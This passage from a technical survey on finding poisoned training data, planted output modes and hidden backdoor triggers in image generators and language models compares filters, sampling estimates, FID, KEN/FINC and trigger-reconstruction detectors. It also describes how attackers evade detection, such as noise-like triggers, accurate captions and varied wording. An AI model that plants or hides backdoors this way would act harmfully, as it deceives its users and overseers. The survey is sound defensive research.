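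| Text-Guided Backdoor, two wordings | 33.9% | 12.7% | 16.5% |

For BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav, the changes that made the poisoned examples harder to find also ruined the attack. For Text-Guided Backdoor, using two wordings hid most of the poisoned examples without weakening the attack, though the attack's success varied widely between runs.

In other tests, TraceGuard removed data even when none of it was poisoned: 5% to 10% of collections that came from one source, and 20% of a mixture of sources. The mixture lost 41% of the examples from one source but only 6% of those from another. Such uneven filtering could eliminate legitimate rare modes while leaving common ones intact.

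The choice of encoder also matters. TraceGuard found all the BadCLIP++ poison with one version of CLIP but only 1% with another. When the researchers resampled the data to vary the poisoning rate, TraceGuard missed all the BadCLIP++ poison at each of the four rates they tested between 0% and 5%. Yet it had found all the poison in the main test, where the rate was only about 0.3%, judging by the removal figures. Detection therefore seems to depend on the rest of the collection as well as on the amount of poison.

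### Must a successful poison leave a trace?

Li and colleagues argue that attackers can't hide everything, because a small set of poisoned examples has to change what the model learns. Let J measure how strongly the model shows the behaviour the attacker wants, and let κ be the increase in J that counts as success. If z is a pattern that several poisoned examples share, and I(z) is their joint influence on J, then

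increase in J = R + ε Σ I(z)

where R covers interactions and other effects that the sum leaves out. If |R| is smaller than κ and the attack succeeds, at least one pattern must satisfy

I(z) ≥ (κ − |R|)/(ε|Z|)

where |Z| is the number of patterns. Some shared pattern must therefore push the model in the attacker's direction.

Two experiments support the idea that poisoned examples are harder to detect when they have less influence on the model. Li and colleagues weakened five attacks without changing the amount of poison, and found that the poison then looked more like clean data. Gao and colleagues examined the poisoned images that TellTale missed in two of their tests, and found that about 60% in one test and 64% in the other failed to make the backdoored model give the attacker's label.

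But the bound weakens as the number of patterns grows. If κ − |R| is 0.1 and ε is 1%, a single pattern must have an influence of at least 10. With 1,000 patterns, the bound guarantees only that one of them has an influence of at least 0.01. The total influence is the same, but no pattern has to recur often enough for a filter to detect it.

Poisoned examples can also strongly influence a model without standing out in the features a filter measures. Li and colleagues accept this, and present the link between influence and those features as something to test. Their features mainly measure repeated wording and mismatches between pictures and text. An attacker can avoid both by captioning cigarette advertisements accurately and varying the wording. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, the poisoned examples were plain lists of numbers that taught a model to answer in German, so searching them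 for German would have found nothing.

Harmless examples influence the model too. A hundred genuine drawings of otters together push a generator towards drawing otters, just as a hundred advertisements push it towards drawing advertisements. A planted mode must have some support in the training data, but knowing this isn't enough to distinguish the examples that support it from unusual but legitimate ones.

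These problems are worst for a diffuse mode without a trigger. Suppose an attacker wants a story-writing model to make smoking seem attractive, and supplies 1,000 stories with different characters, settings and wording. The stories share a theme that the model could learn, and this theme counts as a pattern under Li and colleagues' definition, which allows a pattern to consist of shared meaning. But a filter would have to recognise the theme, and many ordinary novels share it.

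Shadowcast and MP-Nav each link one particular concept to another, so they don't show whether the poisoned examples for a diffuse mode can be found. Improta's poison is closer to a diffuse mode, since it spreads many kinds of insecure code across different tasks. Spectral signatures and activation clustering detected little of it even at a poisoning rate of 20%, and Semgrep did better only because it already had rules for recognising insecure code.

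## Can a planted mode be found by sampling the model?

Sampling can reveal a planted mode that appears on ordinary inputs if the tester draws enough samples and recognises the harmful ones. It is unlikely to reveal a mode that needs a trigger. Some methods compare a suspect model with a trusted reference to find kinds of output that nobody thought to look for. There seems to be no published test of the two main methods on a deliberately poisoned model.

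### The cost of plain sampling

If a mode has weight w, the chance that n independent samples all miss it is (1 − w)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − w) ≈ 3/w

| Mode weight | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

If the planted mode has a weight of 1%, the children's publisher would probably find a cigarette advertisement among its first 300 pictures. If 3,000 pictures contain none, the publisher can be 95% confident that the weight is below about 0.1%. Even then, a service that generates a million pictures a day could produce hundreds of advertisements daily.

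The tester also has to recognise the harmful samples. The content filter from the discussion of training data flags 95% of advertisements and 1% of clean drawings. At a mode weight of one in a million, 3 million pictures contain about three advertisements, and the filter also flags about 30,000 clean drawings. A tester who doesn't know what to look for may notice a problem only when the same odd thing keeps appearing. The tester needs about 9,150 pictures for a 95% chance of getting at least five advertisements at a mode weight of 0.1%.

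Prompts make a planted mode easier to find only if the tester knows which one to try. When a quarter of badger requests produce an advertisement, 11 badger pictures are enough. If the tester has to check 10,000 concepts, generating 11 pictures of each takes 110,000 pictures. Choosing prompts at random takes about 120,000, because the planted mode then accounts for only one in 40,000 pictures.

A mode with a trigger may have zero probability under ordinary sampling, as in the attacks of Rawat and colleagues, so no number of samples would reveal it. There are exceptions, such as the small noise trigger of Aiken and colleagues, which random noise set off by chance in about 15% of pictures of the victim class. Nineteen pictures of that class would probably expose the planted mode.

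### Probabilities too small to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for ways to estimate how often a language model produces a rare output with less compute than plain sampling. They compared two methods on small models. Importance sampling searches for inputs that lead to the rare output. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the scores the model gives each possible next token, and uses the fit to estimate how often the rare token would score highest. Both methods gave better estimates than plain sampling, and importance sampling gave the best.

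Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more likely ones. Their method starts with many of the model's internal states, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats this with a stricter threshold. If a tenth of the states pass each of six thresholds, the estimate is one in a million, even though each step only has to measure a one-in-ten event. They targeted probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, where they found that importance sampling often fails to find any suitable input and returns zero. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, their method beat the best earlier one in one- and four-layer models and nearly tied with it in a two-layer model. The earlier method tends to overestimate, which may suit a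 tester who is more worried about missing a danger than raising a false alarm.

Both studies estimate the probability of a token the tester names, on inputs from a distribution the tester specifies. Such a method might show how often a model mentions a particular cigarette brand. It wouldn't reveal an unknown harmful mode, and if the specified inputs never contain a backdoor's trigger, the true probability of the backdoor's output is close to zero.

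A developer could also extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. For Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, each query has an elicitation probability p, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They define a score ψ = −ln(−ln p) and assume that among the riskiest queries

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

where ψ is the score that only one query in n exceeds. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The formula shrinks the exponent by a third with each tenfold increase, so it forecasts about 0.2% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

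In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, 72% were that close, and about a third were too low.

A backdoor violates the assumption behind these forecasts, because queries with the trigger don't lie on the same curve as the rest. If one query in 50,000 contains the trigger, a test of 900 queries has less than a 2% chance of including one, and the other queries don't reveal the backdoor. A deployment with 90,000 queries has an 83% chance of including at least one.

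### Why an average score can miss a mode

Developers often judge an image generator by its FID, which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced. The features it compares come from Inception, an image-recognition network. If the real and generated pictures have feature means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices C₁ and C₂, then

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one feature, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation.

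Let the clean output follow a standard bell curve, and suppose that poisoning adds a mode of weight 0.001 at a distance of 5, with the same spread. The mean moves from 0 to 0.005. The variance rises from 1 to 1 + 0.001 × 0.999 × 25 = 1.025, so the standard deviation rises to 1.0124. The squared distance is

0.005² + 0.0124² ≈ 0.00018

A harmless change that moved every output by about 0.013 would produce the same score. The planted outputs lie five standard deviations from normal, but the score averages them with 999 times as many ordinary ones. For small weights, the score is roughly proportional to the square of the weight, so a mode ten times rarer raises it only about a hundredth as much.

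Chance differences between samples can easily hide a score this small. Two samples of 10,000 numbers, both from the clean bell curve, would differ by about 0.0003 on average. The FID has the same problem in 2,048 dimensions. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) found strong bias even with 10,000 images and noted that no unbiased estimator of the FID exists. Chong and Forsyth (2019) showed in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* that the bias depends on the model, so drawing the same number of samples from every model doesn't make the comparison fair. They extrapolate the score to an infinite sample instead. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) still describes finite-sample bias as a well-documented issue. Removing the bias would still leave the planted mode's contribution at 0.00018.

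Drawing more samples can't reveal differences that the FID doesn't measure. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) notes that the FID compares only means and covariances, in whatever features the tester has chosen. *What FID Hides* (2026) adjusts random noise until its feature mean and covariance match those of photographs. The result still looks like noise, but its FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for a batch of real photographs. In another test, a batch of features in two separate clusters, adjusted to have the correct mean and covariance, scored 0.003, while genuine held-out features scored 19.5. The two-cluster batch was also closer to the reference than the genuine features under the Kernel Inception Distance, an alternative without the sampling bias. An attacker who merely adds advertisements wouldn't match the clean mean and covariance so carefully, but a mode with a weight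 of 0.1% would barely change them.

If the publisher computes the FID against the generator's own training pictures, 1% of which are advertisements, a model that reproduces the advertisements can even score better than one that drops them, because it fits those pictures more closely.

### Comparing models mode by mode

Zhang and colleagues introduced the Kernel-based Entropic Novelty (KEN) score in the paper where they write a distribution as a weighted sum of modes. The score is used to find modes that a test model produces more often than they occur in a reference, which can be a dataset or another model.

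KEN measures the similarity of two pictures' features with a Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²))

which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for very different ones. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Suppose 5,000 generated pictures include 50 advertisements that are nearly identical and unlike everything else. In the 5,000 × 5,000 table of similarities, the advertisements form a block of 50 × 50 ones. After dividing the table by 5,000, that block has an eigenvalue of 50/5,000 = 0.01, which is the mode's weight. The matching eigenvector has large entries for those 50 pictures and almost none elsewhere, so it picks them out.

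The same eigenvalues belong to the kernel covariance matrix, C = E[φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ], where φ turns a picture into a list of numbers whose inner products equal the kernel similarities. To compare test output X with reference Y, KEN computes

Λ = C_X − ηC_Y, with η ≥ 1

If the modes are compact and far apart, the positive eigenvalues of Λ are approximately ωᵢ − ηγᵢ, where ωᵢ and γᵢ are the weights of mode i in the test output and in the reference. For the picture-book generator, with η = 1 and a clean reference, dogs make up 30% of the reference and 29.7% of the test output, so their eigenvalue is negative, as are those of the other animals. The advertisements have the only positive eigenvalue, 0.01 − 0 = 0.01. A larger η restricts the search to modes that are several times more common in the test output than in the reference.

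The KEN score is less useful here than the eigenvalues. It measures how varied the new modes are, and is the sum of λᵢ ln(S/λᵢ) over the positive eigenvalues λᵢ, where S is their total. With exactly one new mode, S equals that mode's eigenvalue, so the score is zero whatever the mode's weight. A developer looking for one planted mode should therefore inspect the pictures that each eigenvector picks out.

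In tests on artificial data, the eigenvalues matched the theory. In one test, two shared modes had weights of 0.4 each, up from 0.25 in the reference distribution, and four new modes had weights of 0.05 each. KEN produced two eigenvalues near 0.15 and four near 0.05. On photographs, KEN showed that one face collection had more students in graduation caps than another, and that InsGen, a GAN, generated more people in sunglasses than a diffusion model.

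The smallest new modes in the artificial test had a weight of 5%, 50 times the weight of a 0.1% mode. The main experiments used 5,000 pictures from each source, so a 0.1% mode would supply about five, which is smaller than ordinary sampling error. The share of dogs typically differs by about 0.9 percentage points between two samples of 5,000 from the same model, which gives dogs a spurious positive eigenvalue about half the time. Setting η to 2 or more would remove most such errors for common modes. Rare legitimate modes cause a different error, because a reference of 5,000 pictures has a 37% chance of containing no example of a mode with a weight of 0.02%.

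The theory offers little reassurance about small modes either. If the features have 2,048 dimensions and each mode's spread is a hundredth of the bandwidth, the error bound still allows an eigenvalue to be wrong by as much as 0.86. The true error may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't prove that it is.

Clean models also differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues compared five generators trained on the same 70,000 faces, and every pairing had a KEN score between 0.91 and 1.87. Someone who compared a poisoned generator with a clean one of another design would see the planted mode mixed in with ordinary differences between the two.

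### A faster version

KEN needs the similarity of every pair of pictures, and the time to find the eigenvalues grows with the cube of the number of pictures. Fourier-based Identification of Novel Clusters (FINC), which Zhang, Jalali and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Differences in Generative Models*, developed, avoids most of this work. It draws r random vectors v₁, …, vᵣ from a bell curve and represents each picture by the 2r numbers

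(1/√r) × [cos(v₁·x), sin(v₁·x), …, cos(vᵣ·x), sin(vᵣ·x)]

The inner product of the lists for pictures x and y is the average of cos(vᵢ·(x − y)), which approaches the Gaussian kernel as r grows. FINC can therefore add up the covariance matrices one picture at a time, then find the eigenvalues of a 2r × 2r matrix, whose size doesn't depend on the number of pictures.

The table gives running times in seconds on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each model or dataset supplies the stated number of pictures. The KEN times are for its faster version.

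| Pictures from each source | KEN, CPU | FINC, CPU | KEN, GPU | FINC, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 13.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 266 | 126 | 16.7 | 3.1 |
| 50,000 | 10,934 | 618 | Out of memory | 15.0 |
| 250,000 | Out of memory | 3,090 | Out of memory | 74.3 |

Faster analysis makes rare modes easier to find because it allows larger samples. A mode with a weight of 0.1% would supply about 250 examples in a sample of 250,000 pictures, compared with about five in a sample of 5,000. But a mode with a weight of one in a million would still have only a 22% chance of appearing in the larger sample. The timings also exclude the time needed to generate the pictures.

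FINC's developers used r = 2,000, which they found was enough to keep their estimate of the approximation error below 1%. That error could still hide a mode with a weight of 0.1%, depending on how it is spread across the eigenvalues. They also prove a bound on the error, but for two samples of 50,000 with η = 1 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 2.3, which is too loose to help because no eigenvalue can exceed 1.

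The FINC experiment closest to a planted mode used handwritten digits. The reference images were grey digits. Half of the test images were also grey, and the rest were coloured, with a different colour for each digit. The ten strongest modes FINC found were the ten kinds of coloured digit, each making up about 5% of the test images. The experiment compared datasets and did not train a generator on them.

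Neither paper's main experiments include a deliberately poisoned model, so it is unknown how well KEN or FINC would find a planted mode. Their results on clean models suggest that false alarms would be common. For example, FINC detected that koalas were more common in a diffusion model's output than in its training data or in the output of several other generators.

If FINC found a planted mode, the developer could use the mode's eigenvector to score new pictures by how well they fit the mode. These scores could be used to screen future output or to search the training data for the pictures responsible.

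### The need for a trusted reference

Both methods depend on a reference sample without the planted mode. If the publisher uses its own training pictures as the reference, the advertisements make up 1% of both samples and their eigenvalue is about zero. Another company's generator may be no better if both companies collected pictures from the same websites. If advertisements make up 0.8% of the other model's output and 1% of the publisher's, the eigenvalue falls to 0.002, and it disappears when η is 1.25 or more.

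The same condition applies to text. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) compares the answers in a training set with those of a smaller reference model, and describes this as effective only if the same attacker hasn't compromised both the reference model and the suspect model. The reference models have less than a tenth of the suspect model's parameters, so a developer might be able to train one on a small, carefully checked dataset.

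A small clean reference leaves out many legitimate things. If the publisher checks 5,000 drawings by hand and none shows a pangolin, a generator that draws pangolins seems to have a new mode, and a person has to decide whether pangolins belong in the book. This extra work may be acceptable when the method flags ten modes and shows a few pictures of each, since a person can look through them in minutes.

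A trusted reference would also help against associative poisoning, which changes how often whole groups of pictures appear without making any single picture look wrong.

### Mapping the harmful output of language models

*HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 80,000 harmful outputs from 23 language models and sorted them into 15 categories and 57 subcategories. Each model worked as an agent on an apparently legitimate task, such as evaluating a safety classifier, and wrote harmful examples as test cases. It also had a record of earlier rounds, to discourage repetition. The study didn't use prompts designed to break the models' safeguards.

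Every model produced harmful content in all 15 categories, though in different proportions. On a scale from 0 to 1, GLM-5.1's financial scams scored 0.91 for harmfulness, while its dehumanising content scored 0.47. More capable models covered a wider range of harmful topics (correlation 0.55). The link between capability and severity was weaker and not statistically significant.

The study did not examine poisoning, but its results show that it would be hard to infer an attack from harmful output alone. All the models produce harmful text, which Ma and colleagues attribute to knowledge from pretraining, and each model has its own profile. An unusual profile is therefore weak evidence that someone planted part of it.

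Their most useful result for testers is about when to stop sampling. They had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write over 5,000 pieces of hate speech about protected groups. New topics appeared quickly at first, but after about 3,000 pieces the model mostly recombined old ones. Two other models showed the same pattern. A tester who saw this could easily conclude that the model had no new topics left.

To check this, the researchers had GPT-5.5 suggest 100 topics outside those already found, then asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash for examples of each. It produced valid examples for all 100. The researchers therefore describe the plateau as a limit of elicitation, meaning that their procedure had stopped finding harmful content the model could still produce.

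If the 5,000 outputs had been independent samples, the absence of these 100 topics would suggest a combined weight below about 0.06%. The outputs were not independent, because the agent tried to avoid repetition, so this figure is only illustrative. A low weight under one procedure reveals little about the weight under another, since naming a topic in the request changes the context and can raise its probability from nearly zero to nearly one, much as a trigger does. The experiment shows that a flat curve of new discoveries is poor evidence that a model has no harmful modes left, though it doesn't show that ordinary users would ever see the 100 topics.

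### Testing for a known secret

A planted mode is easy to find for someone who knows exactly what to ask. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) uses poisoning to help the owner of a text collection find out whether a language model has trained on it. The owner picks a secret prompt and a secret response made of random tokens, then adds text to the collection that contains neither but teaches the model to connect them. The owner chooses this text so that training on it changes the model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret pair would.

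To test a suspect model, the owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the response is among the model's ℓ most likely predictions. If the vocabulary has V tokens, a model that never trained on the collection has a probability of q = ℓ/V of including any given token. The number of matches among L tokens then follows a binomial distribution, and the p-value for t matches is

p = Σₖ C(L, k) qᵏ(1 − q)^(L − k), summed from k = t to L

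where C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from L. The vocabulary in the experiments had 49,136 tokens, so with the 20 most likely predictions, q is about 0.0004. Three matches out of five already give a p-value of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. This is an exact probability and requires no reference model, because the owner chose the response at random.

Bouaziz and colleagues trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters on data in which less than 0.005% of the tokens were poison. For the largest model, with four secrets that each had a five-token response, the p-value was about 10⁻⁵⁵, compared with about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the best of the other methods they tested on such secrets. Accuracy on standard benchmarks hardly changed. However, the poison was easy to filter out, and a quality classifier marked all of it as low-quality text.

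Ordinary sampling would not reveal the planted mode to a tester who lacks the secret prompt. The models produced the secret response after that prompt, but not after normal text, random characters or other random tokens. The prompts were 256 tokens long, which allows about 10¹²⁰¹ possibilities. In a real attack, only the attacker would know the prompt, so the model's owner would have to search for it.

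Even an owner who discovered the trigger could not always calculate an exact p-value. The formula works for a random string because a clean model would not favour it. But a clean model has some unknown probability of producing a coherent harmful response, such as praise for a cigarette brand. The owner would need a clean model to estimate that probability.

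## Can a hidden trigger be found?

Researchers can reconstruct many of the triggers in backdoored diffusion models, but the three main methods have all failed to reconstruct triggers designed to resemble ordinary noise. Finding an unknown trigger in a language model seems even harder.

A defender may look for a backdoor in a model or for a trigger in a particular input. A company that downloads a generator would check the model before using it, while one that runs an online image service would check each request as it arrives.

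### Reconstructing a trigger from the model

To check the publisher's classifier for a backdoor, the defender can take each animal label in turn and search for the smallest mark that makes the classifier give that label to any drawing. If a tiny yellow star is enough for "otter", and every other animal takes a much larger change, someone has probably planted a backdoor. *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) points out that this doesn't work for diffusion models, because they have no list of labels to try and the defender doesn't know what picture the attacker planted.

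Elijah instead uses a side effect of attacks like BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion, which put the trigger in the starting noise. These attacks train the model to shift its predictions by a multiple of the trigger, so the defender can search for a pattern that causes such a shift. A diffusion model M usually predicts the noise in its input. Ordinary starting noise ε averages zero, and so do the model's predictions. Elijah starts from a random pattern τ and adjusts it to minimise

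‖average of M(ε + τ) − λτ‖

The average is over many draws of ε at the first denoising step. λ is 0.5, which worked best in trials on some of the models. The search needs the model's weights but no training data.

Elijah's search for a trigger returns some pattern even when the model is clean. Elijah therefore adds the pattern to fresh noise, generates 16 pictures, and measures how much they differ and how noisy they look. A real trigger should produce nearly the same clear picture every time.

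An and colleagues tested the detector on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models. The attacks were BadDiffusion, VillanDiffusion and TrojDiff, which also puts its trigger in the starting noise. When the detector was trained on clean models and models backdoored with a different attack, its accuracy was 98% to 100%. When only clean models were available for training, the researchers set a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of them, and accuracy was 92% to 100%.

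The reconstructed pattern usually differs from the attacker's trigger but still makes the model produce the planted picture. The defender can use it to repair the model by training it to treat noise with the pattern like ordinary noise. A quick version of this repair disabled the original trigger within 20 updates, but a new search then found another pattern that produced the same picture. Adding ordinary training on clean or generated pictures fixed this, cutting the attack's success rate by 96% to 100% while raising the FID by an average of only 3%. Ordinary training on a tenth of the clean data, without the reconstructed pattern, left the backdoor intact.

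### Two later methods

Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, object that Elijah has to guess λ. The right value depends on the attack, and by their analysis TrojDiff doesn't train the model to predict any multiple of the trigger. TERD avoids the guess by comparing two draws of noise. Let e(ε) be the model's prediction minus the noise that was really there. If r is the trigger, e(ε) is the same multiple of r for every draw, so it cancels when one draw is subtracted from another. TERD looks for the r that minimises

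‖e(ε₁) − e(ε₂)‖ − c‖r‖

where the small penalty c stops the search from settling on a pattern of zeros.

To compute e(ε), the defender would need noisy versions of the planted picture, which is unknown. TERD first makes a rough estimate of the trigger at the heaviest noise levels, where almost nothing of the picture remains and random noise can stand in for the noisy picture. It then uses this estimate to generate a rough version of the planted picture, which it uses to refine the trigger.

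TERD tests the reconstructed trigger itself, not the pictures it produces. It calculates how far the trigger moves the distribution of each number in the starting noise. If the trigger adds r to a number and leaves the spread of the noise unchanged, this distance is r²/2. A trigger that adds 0.5 everywhere gives an average distance of 0.125. A small patch that adds 2 to 1% of the numbers gives an average of only 0.02, but the distance varies greatly from place to place. TERD therefore checks both the average and the variance. For a clean model, the reconstructed trigger is close to zero, so both are low.

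Mo and colleagues report that TERD detected all 120 backdoored models in their main test and raised no false alarms on 100 clean ones. A detector that wrongly flags 3% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 100 of them. Reconstructing the trigger took 11 to 24 minutes on one GPU, while training the models took 30 to 54 hours. When Mo and colleagues ran Elijah with only clean models to learn from, it caught 22% to 58% of the backdoored models, depending on the attack, and wrongly flagged 32% to 50% of the clean ones.

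The third method, *PureDiffusion* (2024), follows the shift over many denoising steps. Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, extend it and calculate how large the shift should be at each step. For BadDiffusion, if s is the fraction of the original image that survives at a given noise level, their formula gives roughly

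λ ≈ √(1 − s²)/2

At the start of generation, s is nearly 0 and λ is about 0.5, which explains why Elijah's guess often works. When s reaches 0.8, λ is down to 0.3. PureDiffusion uses the first 50 steps, where the trigger leaves the strongest traces, and then refines the pattern so that different draws of noise lead to the same picture. It flags a model if ordinary pictures vary at least five times as much as pictures made with the pattern, or if the pattern is too far from ordinary noise.

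Truong and Le tested all three methods on 200 backdoored and 100 clean models. The default triggers came with each attack, such as a plain box or a small stop sign. The difficult triggers included a large stop sign and warning signs. Each cell gives the share of backdoored models detected, followed by the share of clean models wrongly flagged.

| Attack and triggers | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
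|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, default | 89%, 53% | 96%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| BadDiffusion, difficult | 25%, 50% | 12%, 0% | 93%, 0% |
| TrojDiff, default | 43%, 13% | 93%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| TrojDiff, difficult | 16%, 17% | 65%, 0% | 98%, 0% |
| VillanDiffusion, default | 12%, 40% | 89%, 4% | 100%, 0% |
| VillanDiffusion, difficult | 8%, 32% | 6%, 14% | 76%, 4% |

Each group of researchers found that its own method was nearly perfect and that earlier ones did much worse. The earlier methods may have done worse because the triggers were harder to detect, rather than because they were run badly. Truong and Le, for example, chose new triggers partly because they were hard to reconstruct. A detection rate near 100% therefore applies only to the triggers tested, and a defender doesn't know which trigger an attacker has chosen.

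False alarms also matter more in practice than in these tests, where most of the models had backdoors. Suppose a public site hosts 1,000 generators, one of which is backdoored with a difficult VillanDiffusion trigger. At PureDiffusion's rates, a company that checked them all would wrongly flag about 43 clean models and have a 76% chance of catching the backdoored one. It could rule out many of the false alarms by looking at the pictures, because a successfully reconstructed trigger makes the model produce the planted picture repeatedly, such as the same cigarette advertisement 16 times in a row.

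### Triggers that resemble noise

An and colleagues considered attackers who knew about their defence, Elijah. Attackers who trained a model to resist Elijah's repair failed to plant the backdoor. Mo and colleagues also considered attackers who knew about their defence, TERD. Making the trigger much fainter weakened TERD, but it also badly damaged the model's ordinary pictures, which would alert the owner. These results suggested that an attacker could not hide a trigger without spoiling the attack.

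Newer evidence contradicts this. In June 2026, *TooBad* (Truong and Le) described triggers designed to stay close to ordinary noise. Elijah, TERD and PureDiffusion detected none of the models with these triggers. In the same test, PureDiffusion detected every model with a standard VillanDiffusion trigger, TERD detected 86% and Elijah 15%. The hidden triggers still worked, and the models' ordinary pictures scored at least as well on FID as those from models with other backdoors. All three methods also missed every model backdoored with UIBDiffusion, an earlier attack with an inconspicuous trigger, so the problem isn't confined to one attack.

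Truong and Le probably ran PureDiffusion correctly, since they developed it. Their earlier paper reported that it detected 97% of models whose triggers were kept small enough to resemble noise, but that test now looks too easy.

Truong and Le give no false alarm rates for the detectors. They list the detectors' accuracy on the hidden triggers as 0%. If the test included clean models, that would mean the detectors misjudged all of those too, so the figure is best read only as a failure to detect backdoored models. The main experiments used small pictures. The attacker also controlled the fine-tuning, so the results don't show that someone who only supplied training pictures could do the same.

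Detection methods could also miss a trigger that appears late in denoising. Elijah examines only the first denoising step, and PureDiffusion examines the first 50. Both would probably miss the trigger in TEMPO-Diffusion, Aiken and colleagues' attack for poisoning classifiers through a generator, because that trigger can appear only in the middle half of 1,000 steps.

### Checking one input at a time

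If the defender has reconstructed the trigger, checking an input is easy. TERD compares how probable the input z is as ordinary noise, centred on zero, and as noise centred on r. If both have the same spread, the trigger is the more likely explanation when

z · r > ‖r‖²/2

If the defender has the exact trigger, an ordinary input passes this threshold with probability Φ(−‖r‖/2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. Suppose a trigger adds 0.1 to each of the 3,072 numbers in a 32 × 32 colour picture. A person couldn't see this in noise with a standard deviation of 1, but the trigger's length ‖r‖ is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, so the false alarm rate is only 0.3%. Even a faint trigger is therefore easy to recognise once the defender knows it, and the difficulty is in reconstructing it.

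Mo and colleagues report that TERD classified 50,000 noise samples without error. The check took about 0.003 seconds per input, so an online service could run it on every request. It would not protect against the hidden triggers in the 2026 tests, because TERD failed to reconstruct them.

*UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024; presented at AAAI in 2025) is designed to detect inputs that contain a trigger, without needing the trigger itself or the model's weights. It changes an input slightly several times and measures how much the resulting pictures vary. Pictures from an ordinary input should differ, while an input with a trigger should keep producing the planted picture.

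For a model without prompts, UFID adds a little random noise to the starting noise. For a text-to-image model, it appends unrelated phrases such as "Iron Man" to the prompt. If someone asks the publisher's generator for "a badger in a wood", the added phrase should change the picture a lot. If the prompt contains the trigger word "velquora", every version should still produce a cigarette advertisement. UFID then uses an image encoder such as CLIP to compare each pair of pictures, and rejects the input if the average similarity is above a threshold. The defender needs a few trusted inputs to set this threshold.

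Guan and colleagues report precision, recall and AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one.

| Type of model | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without prompts, two attacks | 0.90–0.97 | 0.89–0.95 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Text-to-image, three attacks | 0.73–0.92 | 0.72–0.95 | 0.81–0.96 |

Calculating a false alarm rate from these figures requires knowing what share of the test inputs had triggers. If half of them did, the rate would be about 7% for BadDiffusion on CIFAR-10 and 28% for the worst text-to-image result. Even 7% would be a serious problem for a public service. If one request in 10,000 had a trigger, the service would reject about 700 ordinary requests for each one with a trigger.

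False alarms would be especially likely for ordinary prompts that give much the same picture whatever phrase follows them. A request for a famous painting might do this, as might a prompt that brings out a memorised training image. UFID could also miss a trigger if the attacker plants a varied category of pictures. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that it works less well when the planted pictures are as diverse as ordinary ones, though they suggest adding other information to help. They also tested an attacker who mixed clean pictures in with the planted ones. This made UFID less accurate, but the planted picture soon became unrecognisable.

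The sampler may also affect how well UFID works. The tests on models without prompts used DDPM, a type of diffusion model whose standard sampler adds fresh randomness at every step. With a deterministic sampler, a tiny change to the starting noise might hardly alter an ordinary picture, so UFID would have less variation to measure.

Truong and Le did not test UFID against their hidden triggers. It might do better than the other methods, because it relies on the planted pictures being alike and doesn't need the trigger to stand out from noise. However, it takes more computing. Guan and colleagues found that about four altered copies of each input gave a good balance, so each request requires generating roughly five pictures.

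Zhai and colleagues presented another detector for text-to-image models at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025. It checks a prompt by measuring how the activity of the model's neurons varies. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) cites it among earlier defences. The detector requires access to the model's internals, so the operator of a service could use it, but a customer who can only send requests could not.

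### Triggers in language models

The methods for diffusion models don't carry over easily to text. Starting noise consists of continuous numbers, so a search can improve a candidate trigger in small steps. A text trigger consists of whole tokens, and a string that is almost right may have no effect. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴² possible nine-token strings. The defender also has no formula for the shift that a trigger should cause, and usually doesn't know the planted output.

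*BadLLM-TG* (2026) proposes a defence in which a language model generates triggers. Other recent work studies what an already known trigger does inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into many separate features.

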